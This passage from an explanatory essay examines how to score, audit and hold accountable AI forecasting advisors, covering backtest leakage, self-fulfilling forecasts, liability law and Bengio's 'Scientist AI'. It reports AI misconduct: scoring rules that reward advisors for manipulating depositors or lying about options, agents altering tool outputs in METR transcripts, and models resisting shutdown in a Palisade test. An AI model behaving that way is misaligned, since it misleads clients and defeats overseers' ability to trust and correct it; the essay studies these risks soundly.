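Companies have since used the method on larger models. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained an open model with 120 billion parameters on about 10,000 questions, using a Brier reward. The model's score on Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always saying 50% earns zero. This matched the best general models of the time. Mantic did not report calibration.

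### Learning from events that have already happened

A developer who trains a model on events that haven't happened yet has to wait weeks or months for each reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on a live stream of open questions despite this delay. Most developers instead use events that took place after the model's training data ends, because the outcomes are available for grading but aren't in that data.

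Testing an AI advisor on questions that are already settled works only if it can't see the answers, and answers leak easily. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* that a search engine set to an earlier date can still return articles that were updated later, and can rank pages by what later proved important. They used fixed monthly archives of news instead, and showed the model only articles from at least a month before the question was settled. They also generated about 52,000 questions from news stories, and found that over 40% of the ones they selected still gave away the answer. When they trained a model without removing these hints, it became worse at forecasting.

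Even the choice of questions can leak information about the answers. If a developer collects questions in June about whether companies will merge by December and keeps only those already answered, nearly all the answers will be "yes", because only a merger can settle such a question early. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested their model only on questions whose original closing date had passed.

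These precautions reduce the leaks, but a client cannot confirm that they catch every one. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, describes one system that slightly beat the superforecasters on old ForecastBench questions, scoring 0.108 to their 0.111 (lower is better). Its developers had found leaks in 1.65% of its search results, and their live test covered only 64 questions, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's. The review describes such claims as unproven, partly because live leaderboards at the time still showed AI behind. A forecast recorded before the event is better evidence than one made afterward, whatever precautions were taken.

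### Forecasts that take years to settle

Live questions do not help a client who wants to know which fund will be ahead in 20 years. The client could instead score the forecaster on nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* did this for 169 people who had forecast long-term dangers to humanity in 2022. The experts in that group had put the chance of human extinction by 2100 several times higher than the superforecasters had. On 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, so their short-term scores gave no reason to prefer either group's long-term view.

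Another approach is to check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, which doesn't require knowing any outcomes. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a fund will beat the market over 20 years and, asked separately, an 80% chance that it will not. At least one of these numbers is wrong. If the model had to trade at its own prices, someone could sell it both bets for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 whatever happened. This guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency. Similar checks test whether a model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, or changes its answer when the question is reworded.

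Daniel Paleka and colleagues, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Training on short-term events may improve consistency on distant ones, but the evidence is uneven. Chandak and colleagues report large improvements in consistency on forecasts of events up to 2028. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the same project, reports that the guaranteed profits a bettor could make from inconsistent forecasts fell by 75% on the "A and B" check and by 33% on reworded questions. They rose by 46% on the simplest check, whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Overall, inconsistency fell by 15% on this measure and by only 4% on a second one.

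Consistency checks can reveal a bad forecaster, but a forecaster can pass them without being accurate. A model that answered 50% to every question, for example, would pass many of them. The checks would also make a poor training reward on their own, because a model could learn to give wrong forecasts that are consistent with each other.

### Forecasts about options nobody chose

A client usually wants to know what will happen if he does one thing rather than another. He will see the result of only the option he chooses, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

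AI systems also seem weaker at conditional forecasts, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before his article and found that they did significantly worse on these questions. In November 2026, researchers there thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on them, though they had no up-to-date measurement.

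Even a perfect conditional forecast may mislead a client about what to do. People who hire a debt counselor are more likely than others to go bankrupt because they were already in trouble, so a model could correctly forecast a high bankruptcy rate among them even if counseling helps. The client needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen to the same person with and without the counselor.

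The institute's researchers are testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilization. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to see what would have followed from each choice. Their results may show how much worse AI is at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones, but a model's skill in a game may not carry over to a client's finances.

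Clients who make many similar decisions, unlike a patient deciding on an operation, can also test forecasts by occasionally choosing at random. For example, a website owner with two possible headlines could sometimes pick one at random and score the forecast for that headline. Over time this would test forecasts for both, though the site would sometimes show the headline its owner expected to do worse.

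### Forecasts that change the outcome

Scoring rules normally assume that the forecast has no effect on the event. Suppose instead that an AI advisor forecasts the probability of a bank run, in which frightened depositors all withdraw their money at once. If it publishes a probability *f*, the chance of a run becomes 0.1 + 0.8*f*, which ranges from 10% for a forecast of 0% to 90% for a forecast of 100%.

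The only forecast that remains correct after people have read it satisfies *f* = 0.1 + 0.8*f*, which gives 50%. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.25. A forecast of 0% is wrong only when a run happens, and a forecast of 100% only when it does not, so each has an expected penalty of 0.1. In general the penalty is

0.1 + 0.6*f*(1 − *f*),

which is highest at 50%. The one self-consistent forecast gets the worst expected score of all.

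The advisor would score equally well by calming the depositors or by frightening them, but a small change can break the tie. If the chance of a run were 0.12 + 0.8*f*, where *f* is the forecast, the expected penalty would be 0.12 for forecasting 0% and only 0.08 for forecasting 100%. The advisor would then score best by announcing that a run was certain, which would make one 92% likely. Rewarding the advisor for accuracy would therefore give it an interest in the bank's failure.

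In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed scoring only forecasts that nobody saw. Suppose a random draw hides one forecast in 100 until the outcome is known, and a program scores only the hidden ones. A hidden forecast cannot frighten anyone into a bank run, so if the chance of a run is 10% when people see no forecast, the advisor scores best by forecasting 10%.

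This removes the reason to manipulate depositors, but the program has to ignore 99% of the forecasts, and the bank's regulator has to do without the other 1%, even if one of them would have warned of a disaster. The published forecasts will also be slightly wrong, because publishing a forecast of 10% raises the chance of a run to 18%. The method suits an advisor that makes thousands of small forecasts much better than one that a regulator consults in a rare crisis.

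An advisor can also improve its expected score by lying when the client's decision determines which forecast is scored. Suppose a company will launch one of two products, and its advisor believes that product A has a 60% chance of success and product B only 10%. The company launches the product with the better forecast and penalizes the advisor by the squared error of that forecast alone. If the advisor is honest, the company launches A, and the advisor's expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the advisor says that A has no chance but still gives B 10%, the company launches B, which will probably fail, and the advisor's expected penalty is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

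In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved that a scoring rule that avoids this has to work like giving or selling the advisor shares in the client's project. Suppose a share pays $1 if the product succeeds, and the company sells the advisor shares at every price up to the probability *r* that it reports. The advisor's expected profit is *rp* − *r*²/2, which is highest when *r* = *p* and then equals *p*²/2. Recommending A honestly earns an expected $0.18, and recommending B only $0.005. The advisor's profit is exactly half the reward that Damani and colleagues used, with the model's answer in place of the product.

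The advisor now has both a shared stake and a reason to be accurate. But Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved that no such rule can strictly reward honesty about anything beyond the value of the recommended option. The company will learn that A has a 60% chance of success, but the advisor gains nothing by telling the truth about B or about how A might fail.

### What a public record would need

An advisor's developer will usually publish whatever makes it look good, so a public record is useful only if the developer can't choose what goes into it. It would have to contain at least the following:

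- Every forecast, with the time it was made, the version of the model, and the exact rule for settling the question. The developer should not pick the questions, and unanswered ones should count. ForecastBench treats a missing forecast as 50%.
- What the model saw before answering, especially any market price or human forecast.
- The scores that simple methods would have earned on the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) recommends a comparison with the base rate, meaning how often such events happen. If only 5% of them do, someone who always says 5% will have an impressive Brier score of 0.0475 without knowing anything about any particular case.
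- Raw scores for each question as well as any overall index. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on ForecastBench fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts had not changed, because the benchmark had rescaled its scores.
- The margin of error. After 99 shared questions in spring 2026, Metaculus could say only that the bots' true average was probably somewhere between 4.9 points behind the professionals and 2.4 points ahead.
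- A separate list of forecasts that are still open, with the results of consistency checks, and of conditional forecasts whose condition never came true.
- Who saw each forecast before the event, and whether they could have affected the outcome.

The record should also give results by subject, because an advisor with a good average can still forecast some subjects badly. Alexander reports that both human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one within months.

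## Should the AI advisor have something to lose, or only the people behind it?

A public record can show that an AI advisor forecasts badly, but it does not compensate a client who has already lost money. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes accountability as a series of steps. A forum, such as a court, regulator or manager, asks for an explanation. The two sides discuss the response, and the forum then reaches a judgment and can impose a sanction. Ideally the developer then improves the AI, since the purpose is better future behavior. Kun's model is the Magna Carta of 1215, under which four of 25 elected barons could bring a complaint to the king, and the 25 could use force if he did not put things right.

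Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction. A chatbot can already explain and discuss its advice, though its explanation may leave out the real reason. It is much less clear how to punish a chatbot. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that nobody can shame or imprison an AI agent, or fine it in any meaningful way. A developer can use a poor score to retrain the model, but the client gets nothing from that. The others who could be sanctioned are the developer, the business that offers the advice, and the user who relies on it.

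### Making people pay for an AI's mistakes

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline did not give this discount after a trip, and the airline refused to pay him.

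In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, because its chatbot had misinformed him. Air Canada had denied responsibility for what the chatbot said. The tribunal interpreted this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. If only the chatbot had been liable, Moffatt could not have collected any damages, because the chatbot had no money.

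The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was easy because the airline knew its own policy. A forecast about a fund can be careful and still turn out wrong, so a court deciding whether the business took reasonable care would have to examine how the advisor reached the forecast as well as how much the client lost.

A model's developer may pay little for bad advice even when the business using the model pays a lot. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If an advisory firm pays $6,000 a year for a model and owes a client $56,000 for bad advice, it could normally recover no more than $6,000 from the developer. A 2024 European Union directive makes producers liable for defective software without proof of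 carelessness, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses.

Courts can also punish a user who passes on an AI's false statements. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had a duty to check the citations and could easily have done so. Someone who asks a chatbot about his own savings often cannot check the answer, and he already bears the loss if it is wrong.

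American law treats automated investment advisors, or robo-advisors, much like human ones. In 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission told registered robo-advisors that they owe clients a fiduciary duty, which falls on the firm running the program. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million over a robo-advisor that kept part of each client's money in cash. Schwab's bank earned interest by lending out the cash, and the commission said that Schwab had not told clients how much holding it would cost them. Although the program had no stake of its own, its instructions reflected Schwab's financial interest.

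In 2023 the commission proposed requiring brokers and investment advisors to eliminate or neutralize such conflicts when they use predictive technology with investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The existing duty covers firms paid for advice about securities, so it does not clearly apply to a general chatbot that answers a question about funds.

Courts face a related problem when one side offers an AI's conclusions as evidence, because nobody can put the AI under oath. In August 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the same reliability test as expert testimony. The judge would ask whether the program used enough data and properly applied a reliable method. The test addresses accuracy, but a program could pass it and still favor the side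 that chose its instructions.

### Why some lawyers want to sanction the AI itself

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that holding people liable will not be enough. The owner of an AI agent may be bankrupt, abroad or impossible to find. Even a careful owner cannot predict everything an agent will do, and having to watch its every step would defeat the purpose of using one. The paper compares holding only people liable to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart, but not the employee, when an employee went on a murderous rampage.

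The argument for giving the AI something to lose is stronger for agents that act on their own than for an advisor that only answers questions. A business can test an advisor before clients use it, keep its answers and check a random sample of them, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. But an advisor that also moves a client's money may make thousands of decisions that nobody reviews.

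One proposal for giving an AI system something to lose comes from Roman law. A master could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*. The slave's creditors could sue the master, but usually only up to the value of the fund. The Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital version for robots, with money set aside to meet claims. The analogy is imperfect, because a Roman slave had a reason to look after his savings if he hoped to buy his freedom with them, whereas an AI system does not care about a fund merely because its owner has registered one.

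*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) draws on maritime law instead. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is distant or hidden behind shell companies. The paper suggests that a court could likewise seize an AI agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software, without deciding whether it is conscious. This would help victims most when an agent pays its own server bills and keeps running after its owner has died. But the threat of a court sale encourages care only because a ship has an owner who could lose it.

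Arbel and colleagues want the threat of loss to influence the AI as well as the people behind it. Goldstein and Salib had earlier argued that AI systems with basic rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, would have something to lose by harming people. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold money, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. It would have to disclose its owners and sign each action with a secure digital certificate, so a victim could always find out whom to sue.

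The prospect of losing resources deters the AI. It needs computing power to pursue any goal, and its company needs money to buy that computing power. If bad advice leads to a lawsuit that takes the money, the AI can do less to reach its goal. Arbel and colleagues assume only that the AI will avoid actions that make its goal harder to reach, not that it fears punishment.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built to optimize cannot respond to norms at all. It compares them to a recording of a witness, which can reproduce the testimony but has no duty to tell the truth. Arbel and colleagues can accept this, because they need the AI only to respond to costs. But a system that responds only to costs will mislead a client whenever doing so is profitable. If bad advice earns $1,000 and carries a 5% chance of a $10,000 judgment, the expected penalty is $500, which leaves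 the AI an expected gain of $500.

The company's capital also limits the deterrent. Suppose an A-corp has $10,000 and gives advice that costs a client $56,000. It can pay only $10,000, so it has no more reason to avoid a $56,000 mistake than a $10,000 one. Like Taleb and Sandis's operator, it keeps its gains and escapes most of a large loss. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owners' liability to what they had invested, though a court could make them pay more if they had given the company too little capital. Compulsory insurance would cover more of the client's loss and give the insurer a reason to test the advisor. It would also leave the advisor with less to lose, unless the premium rose with its mistakes.

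### Deposits that a client can claim

Hua and colleagues have built a working system in which the provider writes a promise that a program can check, such as "email only the people on this list", and deposits money to back it. Software records each of the agent's actions and sends the user a signature that would expose later changes to the record. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise posts a bond and files a claim, and an independent verifier checks the record. The user receives a fixed payment if the claim succeeds. The provider loses the claim if it does not produce the record within three days.

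The signatures matter because an agent may alter the evidence. Hua and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had altered what their tools returned.

In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the agents also recorded information such as the user's approvals in a form that the program could read, while the false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. Suppose users challenge 1,000 sessions, and the agent broke a promise in 100 of them. At the original rates, the system would catch about 64 of those and wrongly penalize the provider in about 60 of the other 900.

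For financial advice, such a deposit could support a promise never to recommend a fund that pays the provider a commission, but not a promise to recommend the best fund, because no program can determine which fund is best from a record of the conversation. The payment would also have to exceed the gain by enough to allow for missed violations. With a $1,000 commission and a 63.6% chance of detection, it would have to exceed $1,570. If only one misled client in ten filed a claim, it would have to exceed $15,700.

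### Copies and new names

A sanctioned AI can copy itself or come back under another name, so a sanction works only if it falls on everyone who shares its goal. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If the twins are happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did and give Betty her savings before a court can take them.

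It is hard to know which AI systems share a goal. A single request may involve 17 copies of one model and several models from other companies, many of which disappear when the job is done. Arbel and colleagues cite a test by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown more when told in their instructions that the machine held the only copy of them. This suggests that some models treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves. If so, deleting one copy would be a weak punishment.

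*How to Count AIs* replies that the sanction should attach to property instead of a particular copy. The AI systems that run an A-corp all depend on its money, and a new copy has none unless the company gives it some. An AI that hands control to a copy with different goals may lose everything, so it has a reason to share control only with systems whose goals match its own. Companies that misjudge this will run out of money. The law would not need to count the AIs inside a company, just as it does not need to identify every employee who contributed to a company's mistake.

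An AI could still start a new company for each task. Arbel and colleagues answer that each company would have to pay for registration and hold its own capital, and that splitting up a business makes it harder to run. How well these burdens deter an AI depends on how much capital the law requires. If it required $20,000 per company, an advisor facing a $56,000 judgment would do better to abandon its company and start another, unless the court could pursue the owners. A higher requirement would prevent this but also keep out small competitors.

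The same objection applies more strongly to Xu's proposal. Agents would earn scores for past performance and stake them as collateral, so a default would damage an agent's score. But an agent could also create its own digital identity for almost nothing. An agent with a ruined reputation has little reason to keep its name, so clients would have to distrust every newcomer, including honest ones.

### A predictor with no goals

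Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build an AI advisor with nothing to gain or lose. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that an AI with goals may pursue them by deceiving people or resisting human control. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and estimates probabilities, but does not try to change anything. People could use it to do research, check the actions of other AI systems, and help design safer ones.

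A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), explains the design in more detail. It proposes first converting most of the training text into records of who claimed what. A brochure that praises an expensive fund would become "the fund company wrote that its managers are better", leaving open whether they are. The predictor would then use all the evidence to estimate the probability that the managers are better.

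The predictor should discount a fund company's praise for its own managers, just as a jury should discount testimony from a tenant's business partner. Suppose fund companies praise their managers in 95% of cases where the managers are better and 90% of cases where they are not. If the predictor starts with a 50% estimate that a manager is better, praise in a brochure should raise that estimate only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. An ordinary language model that learned to imitate brochures might repeat the praise instead.

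Under the second part of the design, the developer may reward the predictor during training for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after someone uses its forecasts. If a published forecast turns out wrong, the developer can add the outcome as an observation to the data for a later version, but cannot use it as a reward or to choose between versions. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting predictor disinterested.

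Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. They group possible predictors by how well they fit the data. If *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and training can multiply that share by at most *C*, then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

For example, if one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could raise that share a hundredfold, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. Both are assumptions about real training that the theorem does not prove. The paper also lists what converting the text must achieve, but gives no finished method for doing it.

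Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from donors. In September 2026, it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help open a Berlin office and set up a computing partnership in Canada. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first is to be a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the action seems too likely to cause harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the organization's safety case rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

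### Objections to the disinterested predictor

One objection is that a forecast can make itself come true, as in the bank run example. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people made the same kind of choice five times while an AI predicted what they would do. The AI's prediction method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their behavior.

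*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that several different forecasts may each come true if published, and that a predictor scored on outcomes could choose whichever it prefers. Suppose a 10% forecast of a fuel shortage keeps drivers calm and leaves the chance at 10%, while a 90% forecast makes them fill their tanks and raises the chance to 90%. Both forecasts are correct if published, and both have an expected Brier penalty of 0.09.

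Bengio and colleagues first proposed asking the predictor for forecasts about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. In the newer design, the predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each forecast, and separate software chooses which one to publish, using rules that people can inspect. This keeps the choice out of training, but somebody still has to write the rules. A fuel company writing them, for example, would have its own interest in which forecast drivers see.

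*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that an AI agent rewarded for true answers in training may still become dishonest in situations unlike its training. The argument concerns AI agents in general, whereas Bengio and colleagues hope to build a predictor that is not an agent. They also want the predictor to state its reasons as claims and estimate the probability of each, but they admit that this does not fully solve the problem.

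There may also be little demand for an AI that only answers questions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that economic pressure will favor systems that act without constant human supervision. A client may prefer an advisor that moves his savings for him over one that gives him probabilities and leaves the work to him.

### When a forecast costs the client money

Suppose an AI advisor gives an investment a 70% chance of beating a savings account, and the client buys it and loses $1,000. The table compares three arrangements.

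| | Who pays | Who learns | New incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A business is liable for the advisor | The business, if it was careless | The business, which can change the model or its instructions | To avoid advice that might lead to a lawsuit |
| The AI runs a company with its own capital | The company, up to what it owns, if it is liable | The AI, if it keeps a record of the loss | To protect the capital, perhaps by hiding mistakes |
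| Scientist AI, with no liability for anyone | The client | A later version, if the outcome enters its data | None from the loss itself, if the design works |

A single loss does not show that the forecast was bad, and an advisor that had to pay for every loss would become too cautious. Suppose an investment has a 70% chance of gaining $3,000 and a 30% chance of losing $1,000, while a savings account would earn $200 for certain. The investment gains $1,800 on average, which is $1,600 more than the savings account. But the advisor would pay an average of $300 in compensation if it recommended the investment, and nothing if it recommended the savings account. The incentive is the same whether the compensation comes from a business's money or the AI's own.

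Liability for carelessness avoids much of this, because the advisor does not have to pay for bad luck. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument does not cover honest mistakes, so a client of Scientist AI would also need this kind of protection. The business that sold the client a forecast could be liable for using poor data or hiding the uncertainty, even though the predictor had nothing to lose.

But that liability would also tempt the business to keep whichever version of the predictor led to the fewest claims. Bengio and colleagues rule out this selection because it could favor a predictor that influences clients over one that informs them. For example, a version that always sounded discouraging might attract few lawsuits. The business could safely use the claims to correct its data or change how it presented forecasts, but it would have to choose between versions without considering which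 had cost it less.
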